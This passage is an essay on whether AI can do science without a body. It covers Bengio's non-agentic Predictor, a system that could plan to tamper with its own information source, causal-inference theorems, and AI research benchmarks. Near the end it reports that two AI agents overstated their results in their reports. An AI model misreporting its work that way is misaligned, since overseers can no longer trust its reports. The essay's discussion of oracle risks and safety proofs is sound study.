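The chemist whose warm batches gave higher yields provides a small example. Suppose the system gives a 50 per cent probability to the theory that warmth helps and 50 per cent to the theory that the summer supplier's material was better. It can propose one of two experiments:

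- **Repeat:** make another warm batch with the summer supplier's material. The warmth theory gives a 90 per cent chance of a high yield, and the supplier theory gives 80 per cent.
- **Comparison:** heat one flask and leave an identical one cold, using the current supplier's material in both. The warmth theory gives a 90 per cent chance that the heated flask will yield clearly more, and the supplier theory gives 10 per cent.

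If one theory has probability p and the other has 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the theories are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected gain is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the experiment.

| | Repeat | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | 85% | 50% |
| Probability of the warmth theory after a positive result | 52.9% | 90% |
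| Probability of the warmth theory after a negative result | 33.3% | 10% |
| Average uncertainty afterwards | 0.85 × 0.998 + 0.15 × 0.918 = 0.986 bits | 0.469 bits either way |
| Expected information gain | 0.014 bits | 0.531 bits |

The comparison is expected to provide more than 35 times as much information as the repeat, so the system should propose it. A chemist who only wanted a high yield would choose the repeat, which has an 85 per cent chance of producing one. The information rule doesn't favour either theory or either result, so it looks less like an ordinary goal.

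Real research involves too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate network to generate experiments, producing more informative ones more often. Another network would learn to estimate the information gain with little computation. It would train on simulated cases in which the system picks an experiment, assumes that one theory is true, and generates a result. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields.

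### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop this approach, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) names the Gates Foundation and the Future of Life Institute among its backers. In July 2026 LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a mathematical safety argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues.

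The new design centres on a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and an Explainer, which suggests statements that might help it do so. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can estimate the probability of each suggested statement and average its answers given each one, weighted by those probabilities. The two methods should agree, so in the chemistry example, a direct estimate of the chance that the repeat gives a high yield should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. *Latent Coherence* (2026) identifies this as the law of total probability, and cites research in which language models broke simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Training would penalise the Predictor for such inconsistencies.

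The main safety requirement is "consequence-invariance". Training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, and developers must not choose between versions of it on that basis. They can add later events to future training data, but only as facts to explain. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls such a system "disinterested", because it has no stake in the outcomes of its predictions.

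The central theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm. They have not measured R or C for a real system, so how convincing the theorem is depends on those two arguments.

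The 2026 paper also describes what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but does not give a finished algorithm for it. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that contain the Predictor. LawZero has therefore argued that such a system could be safe, but has not shown that it could do a scientist's work.

### Where agency could return

Choosing informative experiments still looks like pursuing a goal, and it can go wrong in similar ways. A very informative experiment may be dangerous, as releasing a virus to learn how it spreads would be. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have another copy of the system estimate each experiment's probability of harm and block the experiment if that probability exceeds a set threshold.

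They also recognise that the system might plan to tamper with its source of information. To prevent this, they propose to rule out such experiments and have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it is considering. This deliberately puts it in Alexei's position. The drawback is that the system could fail to account for its real effects on an experiment, such as the heat from its computers.

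Information gain also doesn't measure importance. Counting the blades of grass on a lawn could provide more bits than a trial of a cancer drug. Somebody has to decide which theories are worth testing, so people supply the goals, much as Bennett and Maruyama left the standard for choosing hypotheses to the designer.

Critics of earlier oracle designs noted that an oracle affects the world through the people who act on its answers. If it tried to maximise its long-term accuracy, it might try to make the world more predictable. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling. A forecast that a bank will fail can start the panic that ruins it, while a forecast that it is safe can keep customers calm. Either forecast could prove correct, so an oracle that chose between them would be deciding whether the bank failed. The 2026 design moves this choice out of the neural network and into separate code,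 which follows explicit rules that people can inspect.

A more practical objection is that a competitive AI has to run experiments, gather information and adapt as it goes. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or separate code can do this while the Predictor only answers questions. Together, the code and the Predictor could form an agent in the looser sense. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had already warned that users could build a dangerous agent by repeatedly asking the AI what to do next and doing it. The separation of science from agency therefore applies to the component that understands the world, but not necessarily to the whole system that does the research.

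It is unclear whether such a system could keep up with agents that learn from the consequences of their actions, as Silver and Sutton recommend, because the 2026 design does not allow the Predictor to learn that way. Software that chooses searches or other tools could learn which ones improve the Predictor's estimates, but not which lead to the outcomes people want.

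## Whether causes and physical facts can be learned without acting

Bengio's Predictor would learn about causes from data without acting on the world, and LeCun expects machines to learn how objects behave largely by watching. Ma and Narayanan think an agent can understand causes only by acting and seeing what changes. Part of this disagreement has a mathematical answer, which a system with two variables can illustrate.

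### Two lights that usually agree

Suppose a sealed machine has two lights, X and Y, and an observer writes 1 when a light is on and 0 when it is off. Each light is on half the time, and the two agree 90 per cent of the time:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 45% | 5% |
| X = 0 | 5% | 45% |

Light X might switch on and off at random while light Y copies it 90 per cent of the time, or Y might switch at random while X copies it. Both mechanisms produce exactly this table. A million more observations would make the percentages more precise but would not show which light controls the other.

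Now suppose the observer opens the machine and forces X on. If Y copies X, Y will be on with probability 0.9. If X copies Y, forcing X on has no effect on Y, which will be on with probability 0.5. Ten trials are usually enough to distinguish these cases, since Y is about 40 times as likely to be on in exactly nine of them if it copies X. If Y is on in about five, X may copy Y, or a hidden component may control both lights. The observer can check which by forcing Y on and watching X.

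### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove a general version of this result. They build on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who divided questions about causes into three layers:

- **Seeing:** how likely is Y, given an observation of X?
- **Doing:** how likely is Y if somebody sets X?
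- **Imagining:** given what actually happened, what would have happened if X had been different?

A structural causal model describes a system by a set of rules that fix each variable's value from other variables and from chance. Anyone who has the full model can answer questions in all three layers. But by the causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every model, the answers from a lower layer do not determine all the answers in the layer above, however much data or computing power is available. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also shows.

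In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors prescribe a drug selectively and are good at choosing the patients it will help. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 90 per cent would have died if they had taken it. Giving everyone the drug would therefore be catastrophic, and records of how the treated patients fared would be a poor guide to that outcome.

Bareinboim and colleagues emphasise that, despite the theorem, an observer can often learn about causes if they also know something about how the system works. For example, if X always changes before Y, then Y can't be the cause of X, and the observer only has to rule out a hidden common cause. Astronomers learned a great deal about gravity by observing planets they couldn't move. A machine that watches video also sees the order of events, so the theorem doesn't refute LeCun's programme. But the machine needs some further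 assumption about hidden causes, because observations alone cannot confirm that there are none.

### Reading about other people's experiments

A text-only language model doesn't act, but much of its training text describes people acting. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them. If a report states that researchers turned X on ten times and Y came on nine times, a reader can draw the same conclusion as the researchers. Accounts of everyday experiments, such as debugging a program, provide the same kind of evidence. The theorem limits learners that have only observations, whereas a model trained on reports of interventions also has experimental evidence.

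However, text covers only interventions that somebody has tried and described, and scientists often need to know about ones that nobody has tried. Many reports of actions also resemble the doctors' records, because people usually act for reasons that may be connected to the outcome.

Passive learning can also be very slow. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) describes a hypothetical learner who hears the answers to all questions in English in alphabetical order. This learner would eventually obtain the same information as one who could ask questions, but would take much longer. Bennett and Maruyama's add-or-multiply task also illustrates the advantage of choosing one's own tests.

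### Learning how to experiment by imitation

Text might also teach a model how to experiment, even if the model can't run experiments during training. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with an agent that learned only by imitating recordings of an expert. Each recording involved a new system of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The expert first set each variable in turn and saw what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best variable to set.

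In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The agent then acted for itself in systems where D was the strongest influence on E, and it still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best ones than to those of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent experimented correctly on sets of five that the recordings had never included.

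Another test used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The task described objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object would bring a reward. The model could change an object's features to find out which property mattered. The researchers gave it four worked examples covering only two of the properties, then tested it on the third. Chinchilla could apply the method to the new property, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

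These results show that a learner need not act to learn how to experiment, but it may still need to experiment to discover causes. The five-variable agent had to intervene during the test to discover that D influenced E, and follow-up tests confirmed that observation was not enough at that stage. The systems were also very small, and the recordings showed an expert who always chose sensible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect models to learn more robust strategies if their training includes acting. Still, this setup is close to how a language-model agent works, since such an agent learns mostly from text and can run its own experiments once it has tools.

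### What a successful agent must have learned

Two theorems from Google DeepMind show what an agent must have learned if it succeeds. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps making good decisions after its environment changes. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. To judge each patient's risk without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases relate to symptoms.

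They prove that if an agent adapts perfectly to every change of this kind, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its success. If its decisions are slightly worse than perfect, the reconstruction is only approximate.

The two lights illustrate the method. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y is on and earns a point if it is right. It knows that somebody will force X on with probability p, and will otherwise force Y off. Let q be the chance that Y is on after somebody forces X on. The overall chance that Y is on is pq, so a perfect agent switches to betting that Y is on when pq exceeds 0.5, which happens when p rises above 0.5/q. If it switches at about p = 0.56, then q is about 0.9, which means that Y copies X. If it never prefers to bet that Y is on, q is at most 0.5. The causal question can therefore be answered from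 the agent's bets, even if the agent has no explicit diagram of causes.

The theorem depends on four main assumptions:

- The agent copes with every local intervention on the variables, meaning one that changes a variable without reference to the others, and with every random mixture of such interventions.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment.
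- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced cases where a cause makes no difference to the agent's expected success.

No real system copes with every intervention, but Richens and Everitt expect that one could still recover some causal knowledge from an agent that copes with fewer. Under the third assumption, the theorem covers programs that only classify images, which are not agents in the sense used here. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

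Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act. Here the environment's rules stay the same while the goals vary. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The world model consists of the probabilities, P, that a given action in one state leads to another. An outsider who sees only how the agent behaves when given different goals can estimate each of these probabilities with an error of at most

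$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the upper bound on the error is just over 0.1 for sequences of 51 sub-goals and just over 0.01 for sequences of 5,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and its choice shows which one it is more likely to achieve. For instance, before pressing a button 50 times, it might have to bet on whether a light will come on more than 30 times. Repeating the bet with numbers other than 30 shows how likely the light is to come on with each press.

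This result challenges Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model. If a robot can achieve a wide range of long-term goals, its behaviour must encode a model of the world, even if it has no explicit map. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model if it optimises only for the immediate result of its next action. That exception fits the lowest layer of Brooks's robot Allen, which only moved it away from obstacles.

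The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent can see all of it and get from any state to any other. A laboratory does not fit these assumptions well. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of them and shows that less general agents also contain a world model.

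Richens and colleagues tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The agent had learned from recordings of random actions, so it acquired its model from interventions it had not chosen.

Neither theorem requires the agent to have a body or to have acted during training. But together with the causal hierarchy theorem, the 2024 result implies that if the training data and the learner's assumptions don't determine what causes what, the learner cannot have a correct causal model and will fail after some changes. Pursuing new goals in an unchanged world requires less knowledge. An agent that used only the ordinary controls of the machine with two lights could predict both lights without knowing which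 one copied the other. It would make mistakes only when somebody forced one of the lights on.

### What language conveys about the senses

Physical knowledge also includes what things look, feel and smell like. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales did not ask about a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five concerned movements of parts of the body. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They counted a result as human-like if they found no evidence that it did:

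| Type of scale | Human-like results | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement | 16 | 28 |
| Senses | 4 | 24 |
| Movements | 2 | 20 |

All six human-like results for senses and movements came from GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text. Its ratings for touch and for hand and arm actions agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people agreed with one another. GPT-4 had no hands, so at least some of the information behind people's judgements about touch and hand movements can be learned without them.

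Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the text-only GPT-3.5. GPT-4's ratings improved most on scales closely connected with vision, and the strength of that connection accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. The figure was 26 per cent when they compared Google's Gemini, which had also trained on images, with the text-only PaLM. But the models in each pair may also have differed in size and training text, so these comparisons show a correlation without isolating its cause. To isolate the effect of images, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them.

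Newer models come closer to human ratings but still don't match them. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, the best one had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better on this test.

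In two other experiments, researchers asked models to list whatever came to mind for an abstract noun. They sorted the answers into categories, such as emotions or social situations, and checked whether models and people used the same categories for the same words. The best correlations between models and people were 0.37 and 0.33, compared with about 0.97 and 0.91 between groups of people. The models relied more on word associations and mentioned feelings less often than people did. Larger models were not reliably closer to people in these experiments.

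The models therefore seem to have much of the relevant information without using it as people do. For scientific work, having the information matters more than using it in the same way. A chemist needs to know that a compound smells of almonds, but doesn't have to think of the smell first. None of these tests measured whether a model could predict what happens when a full flask tips, which would be more relevant to laboratory work.

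### Kittens, blind adults and people born without arms

The best-known experiment on learning to see by moving used kittens. *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) describes how the psychologists Held and Hein kept kittens in the dark for eight weeks after birth, except for an hour a day on a carousel. One kitten moved freely in a harness, and its movements carried a second kitten around in a basket, so both saw the same things. The active kitten's vision developed normally, but the passive kitten had severe problems with its vision. According to *Interactive Perception* (2016), only the active kittens could use sight to guide their behaviour in later tests.

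The 1963 experiment is good evidence that a kitten needs more than visual input to learn to steer by sight. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the passive kitten lacked both control over its movements and signals from its own muscles to match with the changing view. Engineers can separate the two by giving a machine another robot's motor commands along with the video. The experiment also tested control of movement rather than knowledge of cause and effect.

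Studies of people born blind test how much language can convey about a missing sense. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that people born blind know more about colour than isolated facts. For example, they understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). This contradicts a view inspired by the philosopher John Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

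In an earlier study, Kim and other colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to order animals by size and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The news site Inverse reported that the two groups did equally well in most cases. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* places more emphasis on the differences between the groups. For example, both knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. A later study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, also found that blind and sighted people share most of their knowledge but differ in fine detail, especially about animals.

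This research is strong evidence against the idea that understanding colour requires sight. But blind people can still touch, hear and move, and they may use these abilities to make sense of what others tell them. The studies are therefore much weaker evidence about a learner with no senses at all, like Chalmers's pure thinker.

People born without arms provide a similar test for movement. On one theory, people recognise an action by simulating it with their brain's circuits for movement. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight people born with missing or severely incomplete arms to 27 people with typical limbs. Both groups were equally good at recognising mimed actions such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors.

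When the films showed only dots at the actor's joints, however, the participants without typical arms were less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded from an earlier analysis of five of these participants that vision alone was enough even for such poor images, but they reconsidered after the larger study. Experience of making a movement therefore isn't necessary for recognising it, but may help when the image is poor.

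*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reached a similar conclusion from a study of people born with facial paralysis. It presents the result as an existence proof, which is enough to refute the claim that a learner must be able to make a movement to recognise it, but leaves open whether most people do use silent imitation. The result doesn't show that a learner could do without a body, since these participants had plenty of other experience of moving around.

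### An experiment that could decide the question

None of these studies compares otherwise identical models that differ only in whether they can intervene. Researchers could make that comparison in a world whose laws no book describes, such as a simulated chemistry with invented elements. They would train three models of the same size, with the same computing budget and the same number of records:

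- The **observer** receives records of the world running undisturbed.
- The **reader** receives records of interventions that another model chose, together with the results.
- The **experimenter** chooses its own interventions and sees the results.

The researchers would then ask each model to predict the effects of interventions absent from all the records. Afterwards they would put all three in a new world where each could experiment, to see whether any had learned a better method.

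The causal hierarchy theorem suggests that the observer would mispredict some interventions, unless its built-in assumptions happen to fit the invented world. It is harder to predict how the reader would compare with the experimenter. If they did equally well, a model could learn causes from other people's experiments about as well as from its own. If the experimenter did much better, this would support Ma and Narayanan's emphasis on acting and Silver and Sutton's preference for learning from experience.

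The reader would have to start with different parameters from the experimenter, because exact copies that applied the same learning rule to the same records would end up identical, no matter which of them had chosen the interventions. For such a machine, acting helps only by changing the data it receives. The experimenter can choose each test to reduce its own uncertainty, while the reader gets tests chosen to reduce the experimenter's.

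*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which neural networks intervened on their own parts and learned to predict the consequences. With other conditions fixed, their errors on untried pairs of parts fell steadily as the number of observed interventions on pairs rose from 4 to 56. This result concerns the amount of evidence from interventions, so it leaves open whether choosing the interventions gives a further advantage.

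A similar comparison could test whether a body matters. One model would perform real chemistry with a robot arm, while another would send the same instructions to a technician and receive the same measurements. If the first model learned more, the arm's sensors probably detected something missing from the measurements, such as the resistance of a stiff valve. Researchers could check this by adding that information to the technician's reports and repeating the comparison.

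## How systems without bodies perform at research

Until somebody runs controlled comparisons like these, the best evidence on what research requires comes from the systems that already do it. By December 2026 such systems had helped to solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, but had failed repeatedly at research projects where no program could check the answer. None of them had a body. Most were language-model agents that could run code, read the results and try again, and almost none was a text-only language model.

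### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is closely linked to how prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that it equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an internal version of the company's model Claude.

He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Volunteers ran several checkers on the proof within a day. They also used two independent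 tools to confirm that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge says he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. For example, the argument uses a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be (IBTimes UK, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026). The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the pair as a skilled jockey on a very fast horse (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

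Claude was almost certainly working as an agent with tools, because a model that never ran the Lean checker could hardly have produced 17 million lines that compile. Claude's role is clearer in a related project, where it had a known proof to follow. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and mathematicians had been preparing for years to translate it into a form that computers can check. Anthropic reports that Claude finished the translation in 11 days, working largely by itself. A checker helps greatly with a task this long because it catches errors before they add up.

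These results show that a system with no body or laboratory can do mathematical work of the highest quality. Claude had feedback from a proof checker and a mathematician, though, so the results don't show that a system could do such work without any feedback, as Chalmers's pure thinker would have to.

Claude and Alpöge have established that the hypothesis is true, but their proof has so far given other mathematicians little idea why. Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read came to more than 250,000 pages. Another team cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, complained that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", as The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports.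 That may change as mathematicians study the proof.

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, provides evidence from many problems instead of one. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level maths problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 98 per cent, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. Models can normally run Python code during the test, so it doesn't measure what a text-only model could do.

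### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Unlike a mathematician, who usually knows the rules in advance, a scientist has to discover them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability with small two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games don't advance until the player moves, so the player is situated only in the weak sense that AIXI is.

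When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched in March 2026, at least two human testers had solved each game, and the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. Each tester saw a game only once and had a single attempt, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The score measures efficiency as well as success, so a player who solves a level but wastes many moves loses points.

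By November several models had nearly perfect scores, but only under one of two test setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps whatever notes it chooses to write down, while the rest of its reasoning disappears after each move. The provider's setup preserves that reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long, as ordinary commercial products do. The difference is large:

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
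|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games, run by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the higher November scores come from its *Results*. The standard November scores come from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

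The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defends the standard setup on the grounds that identical conditions make comparisons between companies fair. But that setup discards a model's reasoning after each move, so the model has to rely on a written record. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was working out the game almost from scratch every time. It also lost access to its earliest moves, because the software deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew long.

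In ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, preserving the model's reasoning raised its score more than increasing its reasoning effort did. At a low effort setting, the model scored 17.5 per cent in the standard setup. Maximum effort raised the score to 62.7 per cent, while preserving the reasoning at low effort raised it to 98 per cent. The model had mostly lacked a memory of its own experience, since neither change gave it new senses or a new way to act.

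GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes on each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for two steps of a plan to change the length of coloured parts. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then one for combat, then one for guards that moved. It used a further program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. These programs are a world model of the kind Silver and Sutton recommend, and GPT-6 Astra built them during the game.

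### Whether scaled models always struggle with novelty

In his 2025 survey, Bennett predicted that models built by scaling up would always struggle with novelty, because they need many examples and a new situation provides few. ARC-AGI-3 looks like a good test of this prediction, because it measures how much experience a player needs. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines learned to finish the games.

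That is strong evidence against the prediction as Bennett stated it. There are still several ways to defend a weaker version.

Models such as GPT-6 Astra depend on more than scale. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on reinforcement learning as well as to training on large amounts of data, and the setup that preserves reasoning is an addition to the model. Bennett expected a combination of methods to succeed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on scale, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He had argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, and he feels vindicated that OpenAI's system now builds them. But nobody programmed the symbols for these games into GPT-6 Astra. If a trained network can invent suitable symbols when it needs them, that supports the case for trained networks at least as much as the case for symbolic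 methods.

Bennett can better defend his view by pointing to energy use, which he counts as part of intelligence. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many moves as people in a run that cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain for the length of an attempt would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Prices cover much more than electricity, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Still, although the model learned from fewer moves than people did, it almost certainly used far more energy.

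It is also unclear how new the games were. No model had been given the private ones before, but developers had known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar puzzles. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A new game of a familiar type is less novel than a phenomenon for which nobody has a concept.

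AI proofs in mathematics bear on this stronger sense of novelty. In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found that this proof combined many ideas that people had already toyed with, but the Riemann proof struck him at first glance as completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. If mathematicians find new concepts in the Riemann proof's 17 million lines, the prediction will have mostly failed in mathematics. If they find only old ones rearranged on an enormous scale, Bennett could say that the model had searched further than people can but had thought of nothing new. It would be unwise to rely on the second outcome, since Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician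 just solved math's most famous problem* notes.

### Experiments without hands

The clearest case of a system without a body running experiments on the natural world is in psychology. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Virtuous Machines*, describes a system of AI agents that designed and ran three studies. They covered visual working memory (the ability to hold in mind what one has just seen), mental rotation (imagining an object from a different angle) and the vividness of people's mental images. The system collected data online from 288 people, wrote its own analysis software in coding sessions of more than eight hours, and produced finished manuscripts.

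The system broadly meets Bennett and Maruyama's requirement for a scientist. It chose a hypothesis, intervened by deciding what its participants would do, and learned from their responses rather than from anyone's testimony. Wehr and colleagues call it a step towards embodied AI, but it had no body by the definition used here, since it only reached its participants over the internet. The method works because the phenomenon can be studied through a computer. A system could study software or online markets in the same way, but not the strength of a new alloy.

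Wehr and colleagues judged the system's rigour and theoretical reasoning comparable to those of experienced researchers, but found it weaker on conceptual nuance and on interpreting results in light of theory. Neither weakness is obviously connected to its lack of a body.

In chemistry and biology, systems without bodies need people or other machines to do the physical work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had used reasoning and code to design proteins meant to bind particular targets, a job usually done by specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests then found evidence of binding for all five targets.

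About 11 per cent of the protein designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, a report by UA.News. Laboratory tests were needed to identify the successful ones. The result supports both sides of the argument about delegation, because a system can contribute to experimental science by sending its designs to people who test them, but it depends on them for the results.

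Anthropic's search for new enzymes shows how much an AI system can discover from existing records. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did. Its DNA sequence was in the databases, but determining its function would normally take an experiment.

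Who deserves credit for the discovery is also disputed. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents did the searching but people had a large part in deciding where to look. The Riemann proof had a similar division of labour, which Alpöge openly acknowledged.

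### Research that no program can mark

The ability to choose what to investigate is difficult to test because there is no answer key. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test in which two AI agents had to come up with something as good as a recent improvement in AI training that human researchers had invented and neither agent had seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their reports.

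Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though their training data included the human method. Once people publish a discovery, later models may learn it from text, and a test based on that discovery then no longer measures invention.

In November Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They had trouble identifying the important findings, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

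Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents two research questions that other researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results.

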